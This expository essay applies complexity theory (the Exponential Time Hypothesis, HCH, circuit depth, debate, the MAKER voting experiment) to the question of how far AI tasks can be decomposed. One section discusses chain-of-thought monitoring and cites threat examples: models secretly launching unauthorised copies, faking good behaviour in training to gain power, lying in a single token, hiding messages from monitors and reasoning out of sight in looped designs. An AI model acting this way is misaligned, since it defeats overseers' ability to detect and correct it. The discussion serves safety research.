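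In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, which holds that, for some constant *c* greater than 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps. The hypothesis allowed large savings over exhaustive search, but the number of steps would still grow exponentially. Researchers used it to derive limits for many other problems. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), one consequence was that finding the largest fully connected group in a network of *n* points would take exponential time.

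On 26 October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an algorithm that refutes the hypothesis. The number of steps is 2 raised to the power of

a constant × *n* × log log *n* / √(log *n*).

As *n* increases, this exponent becomes a smaller fraction of *n*, so no constant *c* can satisfy the hypothesis. But the fraction shrinks extremely slowly and, leaving the constant aside, is still about two-thirds when *n* is 2¹⁰⁰. Simpler proofs soon followed. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) describes an 18-page one by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle, 2026) extended the saving beyond 3-SAT. If a machine can solve a problem in *t* steps by guessing and checking, an ordinary computer can solve it without lucky guesses, in time that grows more slowly than exponentially in *t*.

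Limits that researchers had derived from the hypothesis lost their support, but many of them need only a small correction. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990. They prove it equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2 to the power of *n*ᶜ steps for any fixed *c* below 1. The new algorithms aren't that fast. For the version of 3-SAT whose formulas can be drawn without crossing lines, the refuted hypothesis ruled out exponents that grow more slowly than √*n*. The older hypothesis still rules out exponents equal to *n* raised to any fixed power below ½, such as *n*⁰·⁴⁹.

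The refutation changed nothing at practical problem sizes. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, calculated how large a problem must be before the new algorithm beats the earlier ones. For counting solutions when there are as many conditions as statements, the threshold is about 2⁴²⁰ conditions, even after several of Majdoddin's own improvements. That is over 10⁴⁶ conditions for every atom in the observable universe. For 3-SAT in general, the estimate is 2^(8.6 billion) statements. Better bookkeeping won't bring the general threshold down to a practical size, because Majdoddin also proved that no algorithm with the same grid-like structure can gain anything in the general case below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ statements.

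An argument that relied on exponential growth in 3-SAT was therefore mistaken, but a budget based on the 1.307ⁿ methods would still be correct. This is a good reason to state a limit as a number of pieces in any argument about a real budget.

### What it means that nobody knows a small decomposition

Researchers had built on the Exponential Time Hypothesis for more than 25 years before it was refuted. In interviews for AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Paturi recalled his surprise at the news. Ryan Williams of MIT, who had publicly doubted the hypothesis for years, felt vindicated.

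One example is enough to prove that a small decomposition exists, but a proof that none exists must cover every possible method, including those nobody has thought of, and it is easy to leave some out. A journal article offered a proof that SAT, the general form of 3-SAT, needs close to exhaustive search. In *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"*, Allender and Williams (2025) objected that the article's argument makes an unwarranted assumption about all possible algorithms for the problem.

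People who infer from long failure that no small decomposition exists are therefore relying on weak evidence, though it is evidence of a sort. The best-known case is P versus NP, the question of whether a computer that can check answers to a problem in polynomial time can always find an answer in polynomial time too. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) includes an older, unpublished draft on why most experts expect the answer to be no. The draft describes the many failed attempts to find a fast algorithm for SAT as worth noting but "not mathematical evidence". It puts more weight on the fact that a polynomial-time algorithm for SAT would provide one for every problem in NP, the class of problems with quickly checkable answers.

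In *The Scientific Case for P≠NP*, Aaronson argues that the conjecture is more likely to be true than false. He lowered his confidence in it from 97% to 95% after the Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted, then raised it to 96% after the result about the permanent. The question was still open at the end of November 2026. Even a proof that P equals NP might not provide a shortcut fast enough to use, as Axios' *AI's assault on the impossible* (2026) points out, so it too could make no difference for problems of practical size.

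Claims that AI systems can't do a task in pieces usually rest on much less evidence than the claim that SAT is hard. Suppose someone argues that no team of weak models could run a sophisticated cyberattack, because nobody has built such a team. Perhaps a few groups have tried for a year or two with modest budgets. No theorem links the difficulty of this task to that of thousands of other problems, as theorems do for SAT. The groups' failure is reasonable evidence about what similar groups could do next month with similar money, but poor evidence that no affordable decomposition exists, especially now that AI systems help search for better methods.

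### Brute force in a tree of people

The amount of work exhaustive search takes also matters for HCH, the endless tree of people who consult copies of themselves. One writer, in a series of online essays that formalise factored cognition, asked whether HCH would answer every question correctly. Its members could in principle try every way to split a question until one worked. The writer excluded this brute force because a useful split should hide complexity, so that no worker has to deal with all the details at once. The members then have to find good splits themselves, and the writer doubted that they could do this well enough for the tree to be superintelligent.

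A reviewer of the essays saw no reason to exclude brute force. Amplification aims to train a model that approximates a massive tree of workers, and the reviewer suggested a size of about 2¹⁰⁰. With that many workers, or even a billion, the reasoning need not resemble what one person does, and something like brute force becomes much more feasible.

Such a tree could find out whether any string of 99 bits passes some simple check. The worker at the top asks one copy about the strings that begin with 0 and another about those that begin with 1. Each copy splits its share in the same way by the next bit. After 99 splits, each worker at the bottom has one complete string to check, and the workers pass the answers back up. Each worker's job is easy, but the tree has 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 workers.

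The reviewer's reply depends on never running this tree. Training starts with a model that imitates one person working alone. In the first round, a person consults two copies of that model, and a new model learns to imitate the team of three. In the next round, a person consults two copies of the new model, so the team stands in for seven workers. The number of workers roughly doubles each round, so if the training were perfect, 99 rounds would let one model stand in for the whole tree. To allow for imperfect training, the reviewer supposed that it might take 100 times as many rounds, which is still fewer than 10,000.

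The number of rounds is modest, but each round assumes that a model of practical size can do the work of a tree twice as large as before. This is possible only if the work can be done with less computation than the tree uses, which depends on the task. The essays describe the same restriction as a hard limitation.

A favourable case is the shuffling puzzle from the first amplification experiments, in which the program splits a long run of shuffles in half. With 2⁹⁹ repetitions, the full tree again has about 2¹⁰⁰ workers, but nearly all of them repeat one another's work. There are only 64 possible starting positions and 100 different lengths of run, so the tree contains at most 6,400 different questions. Once a model has learned the 64 answers for one length, it can answer any question about a run twice as long with two lookups, so 99 rounds would be enough.

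The search for a 99-bit string is much less favourable, because every worker at the bottom has a different question. Suppose exactly one string passes. A model can learn the check, since it is simple, but twenty levels up it has to decide in a single step whether any of about a million strings passes. Unless there is a shortcut, it has to learn this from examples, and a billion random examples would have about one chance in 6 × 10¹⁴ of including the group that contains the right string. The model would therefore learn to answer "no" every time. It would be wrong about only one group in 6 × 10²³, but that error would pass up through the remaining levels, and the worker at the top would report that no string passes, even after 100 times as many rounds of training.

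Many real searches have shortcuts, such as the 1.307ⁿ methods for 3-SAT, and a model might learn them. But if a model could replace every search tree of this kind using computation that grew only polynomially with the number of bits, it could quickly find any answer that was quick to check, which is roughly what P = NP would mean. Amplification only needs efficient replacements for the particular trees people want to use. Its supporters would have to show task by task that these replacements exist, because the number of rounds can't establish that.

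The reviewer's smaller figure, a billion workers, is easier to defend. A binary tree of that size has 29 levels below the top and can search only the 29-bit strings, about 540 million of them. A large organisation could pay for a billion short calls to a model, so it could run this tree without compressing it. Somewhere between a billion and 2¹⁰⁰ workers, the tree becomes too expensive to run, and the argument then depends on what training can compress.

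The disagreement also affects what experiments could show. The writer asked whether amplification might work even if nobody could ever demonstrate it with people. One such demonstration would be a team of short-term workers solving the hardest exercise in a textbook that none of them had read. The reviewer agreed that it might, and didn't expect a small number of people to solve the exercise without extra tricks, such as storing answers for reuse. On this view, a small team's failure is weak evidence against a tree of 2¹⁰⁰ workers. A small team's success also wouldn't show that a trained model could replace the tree, because a team small enough to run never needs the compression.

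## How does limiting the length of the chain change the claim?

An organisation that can pay for a billion short calls to a model may still wait a long time for its answer. Suppose each call takes one second. In a binary tree of a billion workers, questions pass down through about 30 levels and answers pass back up, so with enough machines it finishes in about a minute. If each call instead needs the previous call's result, a billion calls take nearly 32 years, however many machines are available. Distinguishing these two decompositions therefore takes a limit on depth rather than size.

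### Shorter chains need more workers

A limit on depth alone excludes nothing, though, because enough workers can always finish in two rounds. For example, the task might be to say whether a row of 100 bits contains an odd number of 1s. Workers who pass the word "even" or "odd" along the row form a chain of 100. The earlier table construction, which works for any function with a one-bit answer, takes only two rounds. It assigns one worker to each possible row with an odd number of 1s. Each of them checks whether the input matches that row, and a final worker answers "odd" if any of them finds a match. As a logic circuit, this is an "or" of many "ands", with some of the inputs to the "ands" inverted.

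A circuit of this form needs at least one "and" worker for each of the 2⁹⁹ odd rows, or about 6 × 10²⁹ workers. A worker who ignored one of the bits and matched an odd row would also wrongly match the even row that differs only in that bit. Each worker must therefore check every bit, and so can match only one row.

Other methods fall between these extremes. Workers can combine neighbouring bits with exclusive-or, then combine the results in pairs until one is left. Or they can split the row into ten groups of ten and use a small table for each group and an eleventh table for the ten results.

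| Method | Size | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Pass a word along the row | 100 | 100 |
| Combine results in pairs | 99 | 7 |
| Eleven small tables | 5,643 | 4 |
| One table for the whole row | about 6 × 10²⁹ | 2 |
| Workers who can count | 101 | 2 |

In the last method, worker number *k* reports 1 if at least *k* of the bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. A final worker adds the reports of the odd-numbered workers and subtracts those of the even-numbered ones. If 37 bits are 1, workers 1 to 37 report 1, and the total is 1, meaning "odd". Workers who can count a hundred bits can therefore use a short chain without needing many more workers. If workers can only apply "and" or "or", the number needed at any fixed depth grows faster than every polynomial in the number of bits, however many bits each worker reads, as computer scientists proved in the 1980s. If each worker reads only two bits, no method of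 depth 6 exists, because a result at that depth can depend on at most 64 of the 100 bits.

For some tasks, researchers know almost exactly how large a short chain must be. One such task is to say, given two rows of *n* bits, whether the number of positions where both have a 1 is odd. For *n* = 100, a circuit of two-input gates can do this with size 199 and depth 8. In *Optimal Depth-Three Circuits for Inner Product*, Gurumukhani, Kleber and colleagues (2026) found circuits of depth three, with bottom gates that read only two inputs each, whose size is (9/5)ⁿ times a polynomial in *n*. This matches the minimum that others had already proved for such circuits. For *n* = 100, (9/5)ⁿ is about 3 × 10²⁵.

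### Tasks that may need a long chain

A long chain in one decomposition doesn't show that the task needs a long chain. In the shuffling puzzle from the first amplification experiments, repeating a fixed shuffle of 64 items 1,048,576 times takes over a million steps if each step applies the shuffle once. But 64 workers, one for each item, can finish in 20 rounds by doubling the number of repetitions covered in each round.

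Computer scientists count a task as efficiently parallel if, for an input of size *n*, a polynomial number of workers can finish it within (log *n*)^*k* rounds for some fixed *k*. These tasks form the class NC. For an input of a million items, log *n* is about 20, so a method that takes (log *n*)² rounds needs about 400.

It can take decades to learn whether a task belongs to this class. One example is pairing off *n* men and *n* women, given a list of who is willing to date whom. In the 1980s researchers found fast parallel methods, but the workers needed random bits and could occasionally fail. Aaronson (2026) reports in *Bipartite matching is in NC!* that Chatterjee, Ghosh, Gurjar, Raj and Thierauf removed the need for randomness in June 2026.

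For other tasks, no one has found a shallow method. The standard example is circuit evaluation, which means computing a circuit's output from its description and input bits. The obvious method evaluates the gates in order, so a deep circuit takes many rounds. A shallow method for circuit evaluation would give a shallow method for every task with a polynomial-time program, because running such a program amounts to evaluating a circuit of polynomial size. Tasks with this property are called *P-complete*, and if any one of them is in NC, so is every task with a polynomial-time program.

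Most experts think that some efficiently solvable tasks can't be done by any shallow circuit of reasonable size, but nobody has proved it. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) relies on "widely believed conjectures" for the existence of such tasks. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, November 2026) still describes their existence as something complexity theorists believe.

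The lack of a proof isn't much evidence that shallow methods exist, because researchers have proved very little about general circuits. For problems like checking a list for duplicates, the best confirmed lower bound on the number of gates grows only in proportion to the length of the list. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* describes a possible improvement that Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed in a long OpenAI preprint of 24 November 2026. It would raise the bound to *n*(log *n*)ᵃ gates for some constant *a* above 0, but independent specialists have not yet verified the proof. Even if the proof is correct, it is very far from showing that any efficiently solvable task needs a long chain.

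### One pass through a transformer

Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite planning a series of actions whose results are partly random as one task that probably needs a long chain. This matters for language models because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, however hard the question is, and each layer uses the results of the layer below. After the last layer, the model outputs one token, adds it to the text and starts again at the first layer.

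Several researchers have proved that whatever a transformer with a fixed number of layers computes in one pass, a shallow circuit of polynomial size can compute too, if its gates can count like the workers in the last row of the table. Under some assumptions the circuit's depth stays fixed as the text gets longer, and under others it grows with the logarithm of the length. If a task needs chains that grow faster than this depth, a single pass must fail on long enough inputs. The theorem doesn't show that any particular efficient task needs such chains, and claims that one does rely on the unproved conjectures. It also doesn't give the length at which a particular model will fail, because it only describes how depth grows with length.

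Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore quantify the *opaque serial depth* of real models, which they define as the length of the longest chain of simple operations that a model can carry out without passing through something a person can read. In an ordinary language model, the readable points are the tokens. Their definition limits the size of the circuit to a polynomial in the number of weights, because otherwise a giant lookup table would make any model count as shallow. Sheffield and colleagues set a limit of 10²⁶ gates for the same reason.

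For Google's Gemma 3 models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated depths of at most 4,490 for the smallest and 11,662 for the largest. These are upper limits, since somebody might find a shallower circuit that does the same job. Most of the depth comes from adding up long lists of numbers in pairs, which takes log₂ *n* rounds for *n* numbers. For a standard transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give the approximation

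depth ≈ *L* × (4 log₂ *d* + log₂ *S* + 17),

with both logarithms rounded up. *L* is the number of layers, *d* is how many numbers represent each token inside the model, and *S* is the length of the text in tokens. With 100 layers, 4,096 numbers per token and a text of about a million tokens, the depth is 100 × (48 + 20 + 17) = 8,500.

A model can carry out a much longer chain of operations by writing as it works. If this model writes 1,000 tokens of *chain of thought*, the text in which a model reasons before it answers, the chain can be up to 8.5 million operations long, but it passes through the written text at least once every 8,500 operations. Some newer designs feed the model's internal numbers straight back into the first layer instead of turning them into a token. With 1,000 such steps, the chain can be just as long without producing any readable text along the way.

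### What has to be written down

Companies monitor chains of thought to catch models that plan something harmful. In 2025, Korbak and colleagues argued that models have to think out loud to do hard tasks, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues set out to make that argument precise. Sheffield and colleagues apply the argument to dangerous acts, such as secretly starting an unauthorised copy of a model inside a company, or behaving well in training in order to gain power later. A model might consider many strategies in parallel, but it would eventually have to develop one step by step. If one pass through the model is too shallow for that, some of the work has to go through the chain of thought, where a monitor could find it.

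Sheffield and colleagues acknowledge that this argument doesn't cover harmful acts that need little serial reasoning. They only hope that many of the worrying ones need a lot. A model that reviews code, for example, might approve a harmful change as soon as it recognised one, and a model that answers a yes-or-no question can lie in one token. The depth argument applies only to harms that take long planning, so anyone who uses it has to show that the harm in question takes long planning.

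A model may also have absorbed a plan during training, in which case it wouldn't have to reason its way to one. A shallow circuit can replace a deep one if it is big enough to store the answers, and a large network stores a lot. Sheffield and colleagues worry that a shallow model could learn from a deeper one's outputs to do things it could never have worked out by itself in a single pass.

The argument also doesn't guarantee that people can understand what the model writes. Under Sheffield and colleagues' definition, a chain of thought counts as readable even if training has gradually garbled it. They defined it this way so that a company can calculate the depth of a design before training begins. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that a transformer could in principle write ordinary-looking text containing hidden messages that no monitor could detect. Depth can show that information must pass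 through the tokens, but finding out whether a monitor understands that information requires experiments.

So far, the depth of ordinary transformers has grown slowly. Sheffield and colleagues found no openly available model with a chain of thought and a depth above 17,000. *Looped* models can change that, because they run the same layers several times before producing each token. Each extra loop lengthens the unreadable chain. The chain of thought of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, documented in September 2026, is much harder to monitor than those of the company's earlier models. Some reports suggest the model is looped, but OpenAI has said only that its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues call the cause of the drop in monitorability unclear, but think greater depth may have contributed.

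Experiments on small looped models have given mixed results. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) compares two sizes of the Ouro model at four, six and eight loops. In stress tests that push the models to hide what they are doing, a monitor that read only the chain of thought did worse with more loops on some logic, science and engineering tasks, but its score stayed fairly stable on five others. When the monitor saw only the model's actions, its score on a legal task fell from 93% at four loops to 32% at eight for the smaller model, but rose from 96% to 99% for the larger one. More depth lets a model do more reasoning outside its chain of thought, but these models didn't consistently use it that way.

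### Debate with a limited number of rounds

In debate, the judge follows a single path from the disputed answer to one small step, and each level of decomposition along that path takes one round. If each claim splits into two, a debate of *N* rounds can cover a tree with 2ᴺ steps at the bottom, so 30 rounds are enough for a billion steps.

In the online discussion that used Plato's lunch as a counterexample, one participant argued that the honest player wins if a debate can go on as long as necessary. Each time the opponent disputes a step of the honest player's argument, the debate moves one level down the tree. If the tree is finite, the players eventually reach a claim that the judge can check.

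A debate limited to *N* rounds may end before it reaches a step that can be checked. It needs the stronger assumption that every question has a checkable tree of depth at most *N*, which the same participant thought was presumably false. Every real debate has a limit, so arguing that a checkable tree always exists is not enough to defend debate in practice.

Still, a debate with few rounds can settle a dispute about a long chain of steps. Suppose two debaters disagree about where the pieces of a puzzle stand after 1,048,575 moves. One states the position halfway through. If the other accepts it, the mistake must be in the second half, and otherwise it is in the first. They keep halving the disputed stretch, and after 20 rounds only a single move is left for the judge to check. The debaters have done the serial work, so the judge doesn't have to repeat it. The method fails if the chain has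 more than 2ᴺ steps, where N is the number of rounds, or if the halfway position is too long to write out or too complicated for the judge to use.

A dishonest player can also exploit the limit. Another participant in the discussion imagined a player who defends "2 + 2 = 5" by claiming that 2 + 3 = 6, then defends that with another false sum, and so on without end. This player never attacks a specific step of the honest argument and says only that it must contain a mistake somewhere. The first participant replied that ignoring an argument is a bad sign, and that the rules could require the debate to explore both arguments, which would take twice as much work. That would stop a player from ignoring the honest argument, but if that argument needs more than *N* rounds, it will be unfinished when the debate ends, just like the endless false one, and the judge may not be able to tell them apart.

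### Errors along the chain

So far the workers have made no mistakes. If each step of a task goes right 99% of the time, independently of the others, and every step has to be right, then 100 steps succeed with probability

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

If a chain has a thousand steps, each is 99.9% reliable, and errors are independent, every step succeeds only about 37% of the time. The same arithmetic applies to workers in parallel if the answer depends on all of them. In a chain, a mistake also becomes the next worker's input, so later workers may solve the wrong problem even if they make no mistakes of their own.

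Meyerson and colleagues designed their million-move experiment to overcome this. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *D* disks this takes at least 2ᴰ − 1 moves, which for 20 disks is 1,048,575. In 2025, leading language models could reliably write out the moves for up to five or six disks (31 or 63 moves) before their success rate fell to zero.

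The researchers' system, MAKER, makes a separate call to gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, for each move. Each call receives the rules, the previous move, the current position and a strategy. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move was with another disk, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk in place. The model returns a move and the resulting position, which MAKER passes to the next call.

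For every move, MAKER collects answers until one leads every other by *k* = 3 votes. It throws away any answer that is badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Such answers often came after the model's reasoning had gone wrong. About one in ten answers longer than roughly 700 tokens was wrong, compared with about one in a thousand shorter ones. With these rules, the system made all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

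Meyerson and colleagues also worked out why such a small lead is enough. Let *p* be the probability that a single answer is right, and assume the worst case, in which all the wrong answers agree with one another. The right answer then wins the vote on one move with probability *p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ). For *s* moves in a row, the probability that every vote goes the right way is

(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)⁻ˢ.

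For *p* = 0.999, (1 − *p*)/*p* is 1/999. With *k* = 2, its square is about one in a million. Over roughly a million moves, the expected number of mistakes is therefore about one, and the chance of a perfect run is 35%. With *k* = 3, the expected number falls to about 0.001, and the chance of a perfect run rises to 99.9%.

| Lead required | If 1 answer in 1,000 is wrong | If 1 answer in 100 is wrong |
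|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | less than 1 in 10⁴⁵⁵ | less than 1 in 10⁴⁵⁷⁶ |
| 2 votes | 35% | less than 1 in 10⁴⁶ |
| 3 votes | 99.9% | 34% |
| 4 votes | over 99.99% | 98.9% |

At an error rate of one in a thousand, each extra vote in the required lead allows a chain about a thousand times as long. A lead of three takes slightly more than three answers per move on average, or about 3.2 million in total. The model can produce the votes for one move in parallel, so voting roughly triples the size of the decomposition but barely lengthens the chain. At one second per move, the chain takes 12 days.

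Voting works this well only because the pieces are small. If each call had to produce 10,000 moves at 99.9% accuracy per move, only about one answer in 22,000 would be completely right, and the system would need an enormous number of answers before enough of them agreed.

### What MAKER assumes

The formula assumes that errors are independent, meaning that a model that gets a move wrong once is no more likely to get it wrong again. This was nearly true. When the researchers ran gpt-4.1-mini twice on the same 10,000 moves, it never got the same move wrong both times. In the full run, however, one move needed 18 votes. The smallest disk had just moved, so the strategy called for moving disk 2, at the top of the third peg. In some answers, the model treated disk 14, at the bottom of that peg, as the top one. At least two of these answers had the same illegal move and differed only in how the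 resulting position was written down.

Voting also depends on the right answer being more likely than any wrong one. If it isn't, voting makes errors more likely. Suppose the model gets one particular move right 40% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. If an answer needs a lead of three votes to win, the right one wins only 23% of the time. If it needs a lead of ten, the right one wins less than 2% of the time. One such move is enough to ruin a chain of a million moves. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes, which could help if the wording causes the error, but not if the model gets the move wrong however the prompt is worded.

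The system also had the strategy in every prompt, so none of the million calls had to discover how to solve the puzzle.

MAKER solved its puzzle with a long chain of moves, but the puzzle doesn't require one. How many times a move's number can be divided by 2 determines which disk moves. If the number is odd, the smallest disk moves; if it can be divided once, the next smallest moves, and so on. Move 12, for example, can be divided by 2 twice, so it moves the third-smallest disk. Each disk always circles the pegs in the same direction, so the move number also determines where the disk starts and lands. A million workers who each knew only the number of their own move could therefore write out the whole solution at once. The experiment is good evidence that weak models can follow a long chain reliably when somebody gives them the steps, but it isn't evidence about tasks that can only be done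 as a long chain.

### What single models can do now

The limit of five or six disks applies to models from 2025 that had to write out every move themselves. A model that can run code can get past it by writing a short program to produce the moves. Meyerson and colleagues ruled out such tools to test how far the models could get by working through the steps themselves.

By late 2026, models were producing far longer pieces of work in which a single mistake would matter. In November, Anthropic published a proof of Valiant's conjecture, with an internal research version of Claude as its only author. According to kv.by's *ИИ Claude заявил о решении очередной математической задачи*, the proof consists of a paper of about 70 pages and some 73,000 lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Aaronson mentions another result from the same week, a faster method for finding the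 cheapest network that connects a set of points. Its human authors checked and simplified the argument, but they credit the main ideas entirely to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

If each of the 73,000 lines had a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing an uncorrected error, the chance of a flawless proof would be less than one in 10³¹. The longest chain is shorter than 73,000 lines because many lemmas don't depend on one another, but every line still has to pass. But Lean reports when a line fails, so the model can try again. With a reliable check, one right answer among many wrong ones is enough, whereas MAKER's voting needs the right answer to be the most common.

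## Who finds the decomposition, and what does finding it take?

MAKER's million-move run tested only whether weak models can carry out a decomposition, since every prompt contained the strategy. Finding a decomposition can be much harder. Even when a task splits into a few easy pieces joined by a short chain, workers who could do every piece may be unable to do the task, because choosing the split takes the ability that the split was meant to make unnecessary.

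### Tiny circuits for an impossible task

The most extreme example comes from circuits. A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so a task whose inputs can have any length needs a *family* of circuits, one for each length. Arora and Barak (2007), in the draft textbook *Computational Complexity*, define a family as any infinite sequence of circuits in which the nth circuit has n inputs. The circuits need not resemble one another, and there need not be any method for finding them.

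This freedom lets very small circuits perform a task that no program can perform. The task is a version of the *halting problem*, the problem of determining whether a given program will ever finish on a given input. No program can do this in every case. If one could, somebody could write a second program that uses the first to check whether the second will finish, then runs forever if the answer is yes and stops if the answer is no, so the answer would be wrong either way.

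A program and its input can be written together as one string of bits and read as a binary number, which gives every such pair its own number. In the *unary* version of the halting problem, the input is a row of *n* 1s, and the correct answer is "yes" if pair number *n* eventually finishes and "no" otherwise. No program can perform this task either, because anyone who had one could solve the ordinary halting problem by working out a pair's number, writing down that many 1s and running the program on them.

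Circuits can perform it easily. For the row of 1,000 1s, the answer is "yes" if pair number 1,000 finishes and "no" if it doesn't. So either a circuit that always outputs "yes" or one that always outputs "no" is correct, and each is a single piece that ignores its input. The same is true of every other length, so a family of one-piece circuits gets every answer right. If the rows may also contain 0s, and any row with a 0 calls for a "no", then a "yes" circuit has to check that every bit is 1, like the machine in *A Note on the Non-Uniform Model of Computation*. For 1,000 bits, that takes 999 "and" gates and a depth of 10.

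These circuits would meet almost any limit on size, depth, piece capability or interface. The only difficult part is choosing between "yes" and "no" for each input length. Complexity theorists call the bit that records this choice *advice*, and no program can compute the right bit for every length.

### Limiting the decomposer

The remedy is a condition called *uniformity*, which requires that a weak machine can produce the circuits. In Arora and Barak's version, the machine receives the input length *n* and must be able to compute how many gates the circuit has, what type gate *i* is, and whether a wire runs from gate *i* to gate *j*. Its working memory may grow only in proportion to the logarithm of *n*. For an input of a million bits, the logarithm is about 20, so the machine can keep track of little more than a few positions in the circuit.

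The unary halting problem fails this test. If a machine could produce its circuits, a program could generate the circuit for inputs of length *n* and run it to determine whether pair number *n* finishes, which no program can do for every *n*. Arora and Barak prove that, under the uniformity condition, the yes-or-no tasks with polynomial-size circuits are exactly those with a polynomial-time program. Without the condition, polynomial-size circuits also exist for some tasks that no program can solve.

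The machine has to be weak as well as real, because a strong decomposer could do the difficult part of the task itself. This is even easier outside circuit theory, where the decomposer is usually given the question as well as its length. A decomposer that has already multiplied 987 by 123 can give a worker the subtask "write 121,401", which requires no arithmetic from the worker because the decomposer has done it all.

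A decomposition that takes a lot of work to find may still be worth finding if people can use it many times. Arora and Barak imagine that a small circuit can solve every 3-SAT problem with up to 100,000 statements. A government might then launch something like the Manhattan Project to find the circuit and build it into a chip, which would threaten every encryption scheme that doesn't use a huge key. This has already happened on a smaller scale. *A Note on the Non-Uniform Model of Computation* describes an attack on Diffie–Hellman key exchange, a method by which two computers agree on a secret key. After a long calculation about one fixed prime number, the attack can quickly break any exchange that uses the same prime.

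Training a language model is another search that people do only once. For a leading model, it takes roughly 10²⁶ operations, enough to produce 500 trillion tokens at 200 billion operations each. The building full of clerks can replace the trained model, but only after someone has done that search.

### One easy explanation among ten thousand

The essays that formalise factored cognition, by the writer who doubted that HCH would be superintelligent, contain a small model of the same problem for reasoning in words. The model consists of a set of statements and one person. Each statement has a *difficulty*, a positive number that measures how hard it is for that person to verify that the statement is true. A statement may be much easier to understand than to verify. Most people can understand the claim that, given any finite list of prime numbers, one can construct a prime that isn't on the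 list, but far fewer could say why it is true.

An *explanation* of a statement is a list of other statements, plus a final one saying that together they imply the original. Like any other statement, the final one has a difficulty, and people can dispute it. Anyone who accepts everything in the explanation must accept the original statement, so an explanation splits verifying the original into pieces.

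The claim about primes has a good explanation. If you multiply all the primes on the list and add 1, dividing the result by any of those primes leaves a remainder of 1. Every whole number above 1 has a prime divisor, so the result must have one that is not on the list. For the list 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13, the result is 30,031, which is 59 × 509. A schoolchild can check these steps, but few people who wondered whether the primes run out would think of them.

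One of the writer's exercises shows how bad this can get. A statement has *n* possible explanations, each made up of one supporting statement and the implication from it to the original. In one explanation, both parts have a difficulty of 1. The parts of all the others have a difficulty of 10¹⁰⁰. The solver can examine 100 explanations picked at random, and succeeds on finding one whose difficulties add up to no more than 100. The easy explanation adds up to 2 and all the others are hopeless, so the probability of success is the chance that the easy one is in the sample:

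100 / *n*.

This is 1% for *n* = 10,000 and 0.01% for *n* = 1,000,000. The easy explanation exists in both cases and is no harder to check in the second.

Helpers can improve these odds. If 100 copies of the solver each examine their own random sample from the 10,000, the probability that at least one finds the easy explanation is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 500 copies it is over 99%. This is brute force again, and the number of attempts it needs depends on when solvers learn whether a choice was right, which the exercise leaves out. Suppose an argument needs ten such choices in a row, and a solver makes each one correctly 1% of the time. If the solvers can tell after each choice whether it was right, they need about 100 attempts per choice, or 1,000 in total. If they find out only at the end, they need about 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ attempts. A large group can therefore make up for poor judgement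 about how to split a problem, but only if its members can recognise partial progress.

### What debate needs and what HCH needs

In debate, someone who already knows the answer can choose the explanations. In an idealised debate, both players can search every possible explanation. The honest player gives an answer and explains it, the opponent points to one statement in the explanation, and the honest player explains that statement or ends the debate. The judge then has to verify only the last statement the opponent pointed to.

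The honest player therefore wants a tree of explanations whose hardest endpoint is as easy as possible, and the opponent will head for that endpoint. The judge can follow the debate if

min over trees (max over paths (difficulty of the last statement)) ≤ the judge's limit.

The writer proves that this condition is equivalent to a simple one about a growing collection of statements. The collection starts with every statement the judge can verify directly. Each round adds every statement that has an explanation made up entirely of statements already in the collection. The honest player can win exactly when the true answer joins after finitely many rounds. In the exercise with 10,000 explanations, the true answer joins in the first round. The honest player names the easy explanation, and whichever part the opponent disputes, the judge faces a difficulty of 1.

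This claim is almost entirely about existence, because players who can search everything will find any suitable tree. Real players can't search everything, and if the honest player overlooks the best explanation, debate can handle fewer questions than the theorem allows. The theorem also doesn't settle whether a dishonest player could win, for example with an argument whose flaw nobody can find.

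HCH needs much more, because its members start with a question they can't answer and have to choose every split themselves in limited time. The writer compares debate to a professor deciding how best to present a known result, and HCH to a student trying to work it out. Both would probably produce the same steps for 987 × 123, but the student may never think of the right subquestion for proving that there are infinitely many primes. The writer found no way to reduce the hypothesis for HCH to a condition on statements and difficulties, and could only state it directly, as the claim that a tree of people with a given time limit and given rules for messages can answer every question in some set. Debate and HCH rely on such different assumptions that the writer thinks it makes no sense to speak of a single factored cognition hypothesis.

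Success in debate is therefore weak evidence for HCH. If a judge follows a debate about a hard theorem and reaches the right verdict, we learn that weak people can check a strong system's work, but not that weak people or weak models could have done that work, since a strong system chose every split.

### Delegating the choice

Members of HCH could perhaps also ask a copy which question to ask next, but the writer doubts that this would help much, because good questions tend to come from the answers to earlier ones. For example, someone planning a video call without a microphone may consider several ways to buy or borrow one before realising that a phone has one and asking whether the call could run on the phone.

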